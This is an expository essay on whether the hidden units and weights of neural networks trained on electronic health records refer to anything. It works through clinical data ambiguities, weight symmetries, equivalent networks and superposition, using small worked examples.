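# Whether the nodes and weights of a neural network trained on clinical records refer to anything

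## What a network trained on patient records consists of, and what it would mean for its parts to refer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple elements, joined by numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts until the function fits a body of data. Researchers fit such networks to medical records to estimate what will happen next to a patient, such as a new diagnosis, a return to hospital, or death. The largest of these models contain billions of these numbers, and nobody chooses them individually or specifies what any of them should stand for. When a doctor reads "sepsis" in a chart, the word refers to a condition of the patient, and one might expect a network that predicts sepsis well to contain something that refers to it too. Computer science, philosophy, and statistics all bear on whether it does, and on what "refer" could mean for a number inside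 a function.

### Coded records

Hospital software stores much of a patient's care as timestamped codes. Diagnoses have codes, laboratory tests have codes from a catalogue called LOINC, and drugs have codes from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe a model that takes such codes as input. They trained it on a collection of deidentified records covering more than 300 million patients, and they turn each chart into a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of 14,704. Low-dose aspirin, ATC code B01AC06, becomes three tokens: B01, AC and 06. A numerical laboratory result becomes the name of the test followed by one of 30 ranges. Other tokens represent stretches of time, and one represents a recorded death.

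This scheme records each blood test twice, with a specimen marker at the time of collection and the test's name and value at the time the result came back. If the record gives no collection time, the procedure places the marker one second before the result, so that every result has a marker.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, built a far smaller model, with a vocabulary of 220 tokens for its hospital data. The token LAB:CREATININE:Q3 records a creatinine result (a marker of kidney function) in the third of five ranges, and DX:SEPSIS records a diagnosis of sepsis. The model predicts both the next entry and the time until it. In each case, a token records what a person or machine entered, which leaves open how the entry relates to the patient's body.

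### Units, weights and activations

Before a network can process a record, the record has to become numbers. A yes-or-no fact can be 1 or 0. A unit, also called a node, takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function g. A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a whole layer of units at once, the rule is

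h = g(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases and h is the list of results. The entry of W in row i and column j is the weight from input j to unit i. The next layer takes h as its input, and the last layer gives the prediction. Units between the input and the output are hidden units.

After training, the weights are the same for every patient, while an activation, the value in h that a unit takes for one record, varies from patient to patient. FlatASCEND carries 384 activations for each position in the sequence through 8 layers, and has 14.5 million parameters (weights and biases together). Curiosity-0826-4B has 40 layers and about 4.3 billion parameters. Both are transformers, which also combine information from different positions in a sequence, but most of their computation still consists of weighted sums.

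### What the training objective contains

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from what happened. For one patient, a standard loss is −ln p if the patient had the event and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted risk. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the data.

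Hidden units affect the training error only through their effect on the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the classic account of the method, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) defined the error as a sum over output units alone, and wrote that the hidden units' "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Training rewards correct predictions, and the loss has no term for what a hidden unit means. A designer can add other terms, but a common one, which keeps the weights small, does not concern meaning either.

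A hidden unit can still correspond to something recognisable. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, such as who is whose aunt. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input carried no information about nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network also got the remaining four facts right. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because the experiment had two advantages that hospital records don't offer. The two family trees had exactly the same shape, and the experimenters knew that shape before they looked at the weights.

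In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that how the weights change during training depends sensitively on their random starting values and on the training data, with each update affecting the next. A designer can log every step of training and still be unable to explain why a given weight ended up with its value.

### A regression and a network with two hidden units

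Linear regression is a useful contrast. It predicts an outcome as β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient after the intercept β₀ belongs to one named input. If x₁ is age in years, β₁ is the change in the prediction for one more year of age with the other inputs held fixed. β₁ may be a poor guide to what ageing does to people, but it clearly belongs to the age column of the data. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also uses regression as an example of a model in which nearly every variable has an interpretation in terms of the thing modelled.

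Network A is a very small network with illustrative weights set by hand. It estimates the risk that a patient is having a heart attack. Input x₁ is 1 if someone ordered a test for troponin, a blood marker of heart-muscle damage, and x₂ is 1 if the result was high. The hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). The score is z = −3 + h₁ + 3·h₂, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a risk between 0 and 1.

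| Record (x₁, x₂) | What happened | h₁ | h₂ | Score z | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no test | 0 | 0 | −3 | about 5% |
| (1, 0) | test ordered, result not high | 1 | 0 | −2 | about 12% |
| (1, 1) | test ordered, result high | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 73% |

The fourth combination, (0, 1), cannot occur, because it would be a high result from a test that nobody ordered. The tokens used by Nagarathnam and colleagues have the same one-sided dependence, with specimen collection in place of the order.

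Network A looks as readable as a regression because each hidden unit copies one named input. In the notation above, W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training would not hold those zeros fixed. Suppose a patient with record (1, 1) had a heart attack. The predicted risk was 0.73 and the right answer was 1, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the score. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from h₂ to the score goes from 3 to about 3.03. The weight from x₁ to h₂ goes from 0 to about 0.08, because x₁ was also 1 for this patient and a larger h₂ would have raised the score. Unit h₂ now responds a little to the ordering of the test as well as to its result. Other patients change the weight in other directions, and over a large data set the changes may cancel. Whether they do depends on the data and the loss, not on the label that someone had in mind for h₂.

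### Vehicle, referent and the tie between them

A semantic mapping pairs each part of a model with what it stands for in the world. The part is the vehicle, and the thing, property or cause it stands for is the referent. For example, "Unit h₂ stands for a high troponin result" is one line of a semantic mapping for network A, with h₂ as the vehicle and the high result as the referent.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers often blur the distinction between a network's components and their referents. The word "feature" sometimes means a component of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. (Williams and colleagues use "content" instead of "referent", and their term is a little broader because it also covers whole propositions.) Keeping the two apart lets researchers ask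 separately what a network represents and where in the network it does so.

A real network has many candidate vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces a shift from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations, and to features that a second network extracts from the activations of the first. The activation h₂ = 1 can stand for something about the patient whose record is being processed. Weights are also candidates, but the weight 3 is the same for every patient, so it could at most stand for something general, such as how strongly high troponin is associated with heart attacks among the patients in the training data.

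Something must also connect a vehicle to its referent, or the assignment is just a label. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Unit h₂ meets all three. It is 1 exactly when the record shows a high result, and the score depends on it. It can also misrepresent the result. If an experimenter sets h₂ to 1 by hand for a patient whose result was not high, the risk rises from 12% to 73%, the figure for a patient with a high result.

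These conditions hold about equally well whether h₂ stands for the entry "high" in the chart, the amount of troponin in the blood, or damaged heart muscle, because in most patients the three go together. Choosing among them requires a theory of what determines content, a subject philosophers still dispute, according to Williams and colleagues.

Duede is sceptical about hidden units. He grants that a network's inputs and outputs denote states of the thing modelled, since people have assigned them those meanings. He also grants that activations are "representations" in the loose sense common in neuroscience, where the word covers any internal state with an identifiable effect on behaviour. But he denies that anyone has good reason to believe that individual hidden units and weights correspond to aspects of the world. On his view a trained network is a highly idealised model with a real target,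 but one cannot go through its parts and say what each of them means. He claims only that the justification is missing, so the correspondence may still exist, and better evidence could overturn his claim for a given network. His claim puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a mapping.

### Three questions that come apart

One question is what the parts of a trained network refer to, which one would answer by examining the network and the data it was trained on. A second is whether designers can settle what the parts refer to. A designer might tie a unit to a named clinical finding during training, or announce a meaning for it afterwards, but it is not obvious that either gives the unit that meaning. A third is whether the first question is well posed, that is, whether it has one answer given everything there is to know about the network.

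Settling one of these does not settle the others. Network A's author can report what h₂ was for, but the predictions alone do not reveal that intention, because a second network with different weights can give the same three risks. Designers might also fix what a few units refer to in a specially built network, even if the units of ordinary networks have no determinate referents.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed in 1902 that a problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and is stable, meaning that it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these tests is ill posed. Even ordinary operations can be unstable, and the textbook *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) gives differentiation as an example. Adding a ripple of tiny height to a curve can change its slope by any amount if the ripple oscillates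 fast enough.

*Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) applies the tests to questions outside mathematics and uses regression with overlapping inputs as a main case. The troponin example can show all three failures. Suppose a hospital fits β₁ and β₂ to its own records, which include many patients who had no test (score −3) and many with a high result (score 1).

- If every test there came back high, the records fix only the sum β₁ + β₂ = 4. The pair 1 and 3 fits, and so does −10 and 14. Uniqueness fails.
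- If eight patients had a result that was not high, and one of them had a heart attack, the best-fitting pair is about 1.05 and 2.95. With two heart attacks among the eight it is about 1.90 and 2.10. One patient has nearly doubled β₁, so stability is poor.
- If none of the eight had a heart attack, there is no best-fitting pair. The fit keeps improving as β₁ falls without limit and β₂ rises to match. Existence fails.

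The answer in the middle case still varies continuously with the data, but Li counts such cases as ill posed in practice. Li measures them with the condition number, which is an upper limit on the ratio of the relative error in the answer to the relative error in the data. The tests are easy to confuse. For example, Li classifies an economic model with infinitely many solutions as failing existence, though by the definitions just given it fails uniqueness.

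For a semantic mapping, the data are a trained network, the records behind it, and a rule for what counts as a correct assignment; the solution is the assignment. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the naming of a single unit in a similar way, as machine learning run in reverse. Existence requires that at least one assignment satisfy the rule; without a rule, any set of labels would pass. Uniqueness requires that only one assignment satisfy it, apart from harmless relabelling such as swapping the names of h₁ and h₂. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this property under its statistical name, identifiability. Stability requires that the assignment survive small changes, such as a few more patients or a different random start, and the sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe makes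 this hard to achieve. If the best reading of the hidden units changed from heart damage in one training run to doctors' ordering habits in the next, the mapping would be unstable even if each run had exactly one correct reading.

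## What the records themselves stand for

Duede doubts that hidden units correspond to anything but accepts that inputs and outputs do, because people have assigned them meanings. In clinical data, those meanings are less definite than they appear from the column headings, and any hidden unit that tracks an input column is ambiguous in the same way.

### Four candidates for "high troponin"

In network A, the small hand-built example, unit h₂ takes the value 1 when the record shows a high troponin result. At least four things could be its referent:

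- the entry that the laboratory's system wrote into the record
- the condition of the heart
- the clinician's suspicion of a heart attack, and the care that follows from it
- the risk of the outcome that the network predicts, which here is a heart attack

In a typical heart attack all four occur together. They come apart in other patients, as these invented cases show.

| Patient | Entry reads "high" | Heart muscle damaged | Doctor suspects a heart attack and acts | Predicted outcome (heart attack) |
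|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical heart attack | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Painless heart attack at home, no test | no | yes | no | yes |
| Healthy heart, but the laboratory mixed up two samples | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chest pain from a pulled muscle, normal result, kept in overnight | no | no | yes | no |
| Inflamed heart muscle, which the doctor recognises | yes | yes | no | no |

No two columns match in every row, so which patients a unit is wrong about depends on whether we take it to stand for the entry or the heart. When the laboratory mixes up two samples, for example, h₂ = 1 is correct about the entry but wrong about the patient's heart.

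Drivers take a fuel gauge to show how much fuel is in the tank, although it responds only to the position of a float. Similarly, Network A could refer to something beyond the entries in the first column, even though it receives only those entries. Theories of content disagree about when a representation refers to something distant rather than something near. Data can show how closely each candidate referent correlates with the entries, and for many tests the clinician's suspicion correlates surprisingly closely.

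### Test results and the decision to test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared laboratory results with the orders for those tests as predictors of survival. They studied 272 common tests with numerical results, using the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. Patients counted as survivors if their records showed them as alive three years after that year ended.

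They first looked only at whether patients had each test, ignoring the results. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having the test predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die than patients who did not. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others common in routine check-ups.

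They then compared how well survival was predicted by the test result (its value and any flag marking it as high or low) and by the timing of the order. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, for patients with two tests of the same kind in a row, the gap between them. They could fit the two-test models for 210 tests. For 36 of these, neither result nor timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. For 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

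White blood cell counts show how this can happen. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. Agniel and colleagues point out that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The hour of the test reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient could not wait, though it has no effect on the patient's health. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of the difference.

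The 68% figure depends a good deal on the gap between tests. When the models used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the value or its flag for 126 of 248 tests and the hour or day for 118. The models were also deliberately simple, each using one kind of test, so a network with thousands of inputs may rely on timing less. Some of the timing effect may be biological, since certain blood values rise and fall over the day.

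Troponin was one of the exceptions. For both versions of the test, the result predicted survival better than the timing did, although the two together predicted it best. The heart is therefore a stronger candidate for what h₂ refers to than the body's condition would be for a unit that tracks white-cell counts. The clinician's suspicion still adds information that the result lacks.

The number of entries in a record is also informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, who are severely ill, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. A network could estimate how ill someone is by counting entries, without using the recorded values.

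Missing values can be harder to interpret than recorded ones. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues analysed records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a heart rate of 0 in the data. The people who compiled the data had entered 0 when nobody measured the rate or when they assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. In that column, 0 stands for something closer to "no cause for concern" than to a heart rate. A blood test of kidney function was coded the same way, and the model gave a lower risk to patients without a measurement, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well.

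### Treatment hidden in the outcomes

The same pneumonia data contain a well-known case in which treatment reversed the apparent meaning of an input. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

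Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to reduce deaths. In a later talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home, 6% die in intensive care, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die under their usual care. If nearly every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show the 6% death rate and almost nothing of the 20%. A model that fits these records well has to predict a lower risk for asthma patients, as if asthma were protective. The fourth candidate, the risk of the outcome, could therefore mean either the risk under the care patients usually receive or the risk if they go home. A hospital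 deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk if they go home, but the records supply the risk under usual care.

The project's researchers decided against using the networks on patients, although they had not found an "asthma unit" in the networks. They reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have done so too. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they worried mainly about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see its asthma coefficient and change it.

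The worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate model whose terms people can inspect one by one, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained the last two effects as well, but they had not checked.

In another talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get, and under that care asthma does go with lower risk. The model's asthma term, with the same numbers for both uses, is accurate if it refers to risk under that care but dangerously wrong if it refers to the risk that matters for deciding on treatment.

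### Which kidney injury?

Before training starts, someone has to choose which outcome the network will predict, but outcomes, like inputs, reach the network as entries in the records. This is true even of death. The two Boston hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients' details against a federal file, and errors in the details or the file could produce a false match or miss a real one.

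Diagnoses involve many more choices. Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2021), in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*, argue that medical AI can be a "semantic" black box as well as a mathematical one, meaning that an output can look unequivocal and still signify several different conditions. Their main example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The widely accepted KDIGO criteria define it by a rise in blood creatinine or a fall in urine output.

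A programmer who turns the criteria for acute kidney injury into code has to choose a baseline for measuring the rise in creatinine. Pierce and colleagues list five possible baselines, including a value from before the hospital stay, a value worked backwards from a formula, and the lowest value from earlier in the same stay. Urine can also be measured either hour by hour or as a 12-hour total. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different interpretations of the criteria in publications on automated detection. They also report that 95% of studies on automated detection left out urine, because creatinine values are much easier to get from a database. A doctor who receives an alert for "acute kidney injury" usually can't see which of these choices were used to produce it.

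These choices greatly affect who counts as having acute kidney injury and when it appears to begin. *Different applications of the KDIGO criteria for AKI lead to different incidences* (2020) applied 30 versions of the criteria to the same 1,010 critically ill patients, and the share with kidney injury ranged from 28% to 75%. In *Incidence of acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, Koeze, Keus and colleagues (2016) found it in 15% to 21% of 1,376 intensive-care patients when they used creatinine alone, and in 35% to 38% when they added urine output. Adding urine output also reduced the median time to detection from 24 hours to 13.

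The label's association with death can also depend on the baseline. *Prognostic robustness of serum creatinine based AKI definitions in patients with sepsis* (2015) compared three baselines for calculating the same rise in creatinine. When the rise was measured from the value at admission, 44.4% of the patients who met the definition died in intensive care, against 18.7% of the other patients. When it was measured from an earlier or an estimated value, mortality did not differ between the two groups. Networks trained on these labels would learn to predict different things, even though the labels have the same name.

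Pierce and colleagues concede that the confusion predates automation, but they argue that a specialist can check which criteria apply to a patient, whereas an algorithm repeats one hidden choice across thousands of patients. Publishing the exact rule behind the labels would help doctors by telling them which entry the network predicts, but it would not settle whether that entry corresponds to damage in the kidney. Access to care would also still affect the labels. Poorer patients are less likely to have an earlier creatinine value on file, so kidneys in the same condition could get different labels.

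Whether a patient gets a diagnosis code can also depend partly on the price of the treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of two fluids for treating sepsis, albumin and the cheaper crystalloids. Patients who receive albumin are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis because their treatment costs more, while among patients on crystalloids only the most severe cases get the code. Small errors of this kind can matter. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) checked an automated selection of pneumonia patients against a reliable standard and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the measured mortality.

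### From entries to learned numbers

A network can compress all of these entries into a list of unnamed numbers. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained an early large example, *Deep Patient*, on the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* (2018) describes the input as the number and co-occurrence of clinical events.

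Deep Patient is a stack of three denoising autoencoders. A denoising autoencoder takes a record, corrupts part of it, and learns to reproduce the original from what is left. It can do this well only if its hidden units carry information about which entries tend to go together. Each autoencoder after the first takes the hidden activations of the one below as its input, and the activations at the top are the patient's vector. Miotto and colleagues used these vectors to predict 78 diseases in 76,214 test patients.

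*The Revival of the Notes Field* (2019) reports an AUC of 0.77, an accuracy of 93% and an F-score of 0.18. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Most patients don't develop most diseases, so a model that always predicted "no" would also be right most of the time. A low F-score means that a model misses many real cases or raises many false alarms.

The autoencoders were trained without any disease as a target, so there is little reason to think the vector stands for the risk of a particular outcome. It could still stand for any of the other three candidates. A troponin order and a heart-attack code may appear together because the heart is damaged, because doctors follow a protocol, or because a coder has to justify a bill. All three help the network fill in missing entries, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

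Recent transformers allow a more direct test, because they generate possible continuations of a patient's record. Sainsbury and colleagues used this to test what FlatASCEND had learned about drugs. For each comparison, they made two copies of the histories of 500 hospital patients, inserted a different medication into each copy, and compared the continuations. The model had learned some facts about who gets treated. Insulin lowers glucose, but in the simulations it raised glucose by 0.104 of one of the model's five ranges, because doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is high. Vasopressors, which doctors use to raise dangerously low blood pressure, were associated with a simulated death rate 6.9 percentage points higher.

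Other effects went in the direction pharmacology predicts. Steroids raised glucose, warfarin slowed clotting, and diuretics lowered potassium. Sainsbury and colleagues count four of the ten comparisons as genuine drug effects, two as correct reflections of who receives the treatment, and four as wrong. Six correct directions out of ten is about what guessing would give. A wider set of 26 comparisons, with 20 correct, is more persuasive, although some of the comparisons overlap.

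Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to tell the two kinds of pattern apart by shuffling the entries in each patient's history. The effect of steroids on glucose fell by half, from 0.155 to 0.077, and the effect of diuretics on potassium fell by about as much. The misleading insulin effect hardly changed, going from 0.047 to 0.054. They suggest that the model uses the individual patient's situation for real drug effects, and a general pattern in the data for insulin. Shuffling would be a useful way to separate disease from care, but the evidence for it is three comparisons, only one of which involved a pattern of care.

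Testing the model on other hospitals' records gave a clearer result. On records like those it had trained on, FlatASCEND had a perplexity of 6.3, roughly equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens. On records from 208 other hospitals, its perplexity was 776, whereas assigning equal probability to each of its 220 tokens would have given 220. The main reason was that diagnoses made up 18.1% of the entries in the new data, compared with 1.5% in the old. This twelvefold difference is far more likely to come from how the databases record illness than from how ill the patients were. Brief further training lowered the perplexity to 27.4. Much of what the model had learned was evidently about one institution's records.

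Delphi-2M gives some evidence that a model trained on clinical records can learn more than recording habits. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on the diagnoses of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large research cohort. It still made useful predictions when they tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. A model that had learned only British recording habits should have failed there, although the two countries' health systems may share many habits. They also report that the model learnt biases from its training data.

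Delphi-2M predicts when a diagnosis will first appear in the record. Agniel and colleagues note that the date on a diabetes code is when a physician made the diagnosis, and that the disease may have begun long before. A single blood marker, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did, as one would expect if a history of codes is an indirect measure of the body.

### A complete account of the hidden units

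Researchers can write down exactly how every hidden unit in network A depends on the inputs, but that description doesn't determine whether h₂ misrepresents the patient whose sample the laboratory mixed up.

Settling that requires a theory of content, as well as facts about laboratories, doctors and billing offices that are not in the weights. Those facts can change while the network stays the same. For example, unit h₁ is 1 when someone has ordered a troponin test, which today usually means that a doctor was worried. If a hospital began testing every patient who arrived, the formula for h₁ would not change, but h₁ would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried.

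## Why the value of a single weight does not fix a meaning

When a hospital begins testing every patient, unit h₁ indicates something different, even though its weights stay the same. The weights can also change a great deal while every prediction stays the same, because one can reorder the hidden units, rescale them, or replace them with units that compute different quantities. That makes it hard to claim that one number, such as the 3 in network A, stands for anything by itself.

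### Reordering and rescaling

Network A has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁) for the ordering of a troponin test and h₂ = ReLU(x₂) for a high result, and computes the score z = −3 + h₁ + 3·h₂. Swapping the two units along with their weights only reorders the terms of the sum, so the score stays the same, but the weight from the second hidden unit to the score is now 1 instead of 3. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) explains that such a permutation leaves the output unchanged whatever the activation function. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all giving the same output. A unit's position in its layer therefore carries no information, and there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one hospital's model to resemble unit 7 in another's.

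Rescaling relies on a property of ReLU. Multiplying a number by 10 before applying ReLU gives the same result as multiplying by 10 afterwards. So one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and its bias by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10, and leave every prediction as it was. For unit h₂ in network A, whose bias is zero, three of the possible versions are:

| Weight from x₂ to h₂ | Value of h₂ when the result is high | Weight from h₂ to the score | Amount added to the score |
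|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 300 | 3 |

An outgoing weight alone can't stand for something general, such as how strongly high troponin is associated with heart attacks, because changing it from 3 to 0.3 or 300 leaves the network's output the same if the incoming weight is rescaled to compensate. The product of the two weights is a better candidate, because it is 3 in every row. Regression coefficients also depend on a choice of scale. The coefficient for age, for example, is a twelfth as large when age is in months rather than years. But the column heading in the data set shows which scale applies, while hidden units have no headings.

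*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out that each hidden unit has its own free multiplier, so a network with 1,000 ReLU units has 1,000 of them. Training often removes this freedom by penalising large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 10 for the pair 1 and 3, and about 100 for the pair 10 and 0.3. Among pairs with a product of 3, the penalty is smallest when both weights are √3, or about 1.73, which gives a penalty of 6. The penalty therefore fixes the scale of the weights for a reason unrelated to troponin.

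Both operations preserve the signs of a unit's weights, because the multiplier has to be positive. They also keep zero weights at zero and leave the ratios among the unit's incoming weights unchanged. "This unit responds to the result and ignores the order" is therefore as true of a rescaled h₂ as of the original. For this reason, mathematicians who ask whether a function determines a network's weights usually ignore both kinds of change. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), for example, aims to identify only the equivalence class, the family of weights that permutation and positive rescaling turn into one another.

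### Two networks that agree on every patient

Network B takes the same two inputs as network A and computes different things from them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z = −3 − h₁ + 2·h₂

| Record (x₁, x₂) | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) no test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 0) ordered, not high | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 | −2 |
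| (1, 1) ordered, high | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) impossible | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |

The two networks give the same score on each of the three records a patient can have. But the first unit of network B is 1 only when someone ordered the test and the result was normal, and the second counts how many of the two inputs are 1. No unit in B copies the high result. A doctor who saw only network B might sensibly say that each piece of evidence of concern raises the risk by two points and a reassuring result lowers it by one. Another doctor, looking at network A, would say that a test order adds one point and a high result adds three. Each account fits its own network, even though the two networks treat all patients identically.

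Reordering and rescaling cannot turn A into B, because each hidden unit in A has one incoming weight of zero, both operations preserve zeros, and B has no zeros.

The networks give the same score because a high result requires a test, so x₁ is at least as large as x₂ in every possible record. Neither x₁ − x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. B's score is therefore −3 − (x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂), which simplifies to −3 + x₁ + 3x₂, the same as A's. The hidden layers are two of infinitely many ways to split up this sum.

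Some of these change a weight's sign even when its unit still computes the same thing. For example, one variant keeps h₂ = ReLU(x₂) from network A but changes the other unit to h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 5x₂) and the score to −3 + h₁ − 2·h₂. For a patient with a high result, h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 1, so the score is 1, as before. The scores for the other two records are also unchanged. Unit h₂ still copies the high result exactly, but its weight is now −2, and anyone reading that weight alone would conclude that high troponin protects against heart attacks. This variant also agrees with A on the impossible record.

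*Not all solutions are created equal* describes a related way to change the weights, called input-nullspace invariance. If some combination of the inputs is zero in every record, adding any multiple of it to the weighted sum in a first-layer unit doesn't change the network's output on those records. In a hospital where every troponin test came back high, x₁ − x₂ would always be zero. ReLU(x₂) could then become ReLU(7x₁ − 6x₂), whose weights we would interpret quite differently, without changing any patient's score. Network B is a stronger example because it matches A even when the data include normal results.

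A and B differ on the record (0, 1), where A predicts a risk of 50% and B about 27%. But no patient can have that record, so no further data from real patients could give a reason to prefer either. The specimen markers in Curiosity-0826-4B's data similarly rule out some records.

### One content in several units

Network B no longer has a single unit for a high result, but its hidden units still encode that information. Half the difference between them, (h₂ − h₁)/2, is 0 for the first two records and 1 for the third, which matches x₂. The two units together represent the high result, and they also represent whether someone ordered the test, which is (h₁ + h₂)/2.

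This is a small case of distributed representation, in which many units together represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things. Duede uses biological classification to illustrate one version of the idea, which goes back to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Each broad category covers many families of organisms, and the overlap of several categories identifies one family. A clinical network might, for example, switch on units 1 and 2 for pneumonia, units 1 and 3 for kidney failure, and units 2 and 3 for heart failure. If unit 1 is on, the patient has pneumonia or kidney failure, and one has to check another unit to know which.

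In that example three units carry three conditions, so a different arrangement could have given each condition its own unit. That is impossible in superposition, where a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard demonstration from Elhage and colleagues, which trains a network to reconstruct its inputs after passing them through a layer with fewer units than there are inputs. Only a few inputs are active at a time.

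Suppose the layer has two units, u₁ and u₂, which can take negative values, and three diagnoses have to pass through it. Each diagnosis has a direction, and the three directions are spaced evenly around a circle. Heart attack is (1, 0), sepsis is (−0.5, 0.87) and kidney injury is (−0.5, −0.87). A patient's activations are the sum of the directions for the patient's diagnoses. To recover a diagnosis, the network multiplies u₁ by the first number in that diagnosis's direction and u₂ by the second, adds the products, and applies ReLU.

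| Patient has | u₁ | u₂ | Recovered: heart attack | Recovered: sepsis | Recovered: kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sepsis | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| kidney injury | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sepsis and kidney injury | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three diagnoses without error if each patient has only one. Overlap adds −0.5 to each of the two wrong diagnoses, and ReLU sets these negative values to zero. If a patient has two diagnoses, the recovered value of each falls by half. If a patient has all three, the directions cancel and the patient appears to have none. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together, but diagnoses often do (sepsis is a common cause of kidney injury). One might expect networks trained on hospital records to represent such pairs with less overlap,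 though this toy case is not evidence that they do.

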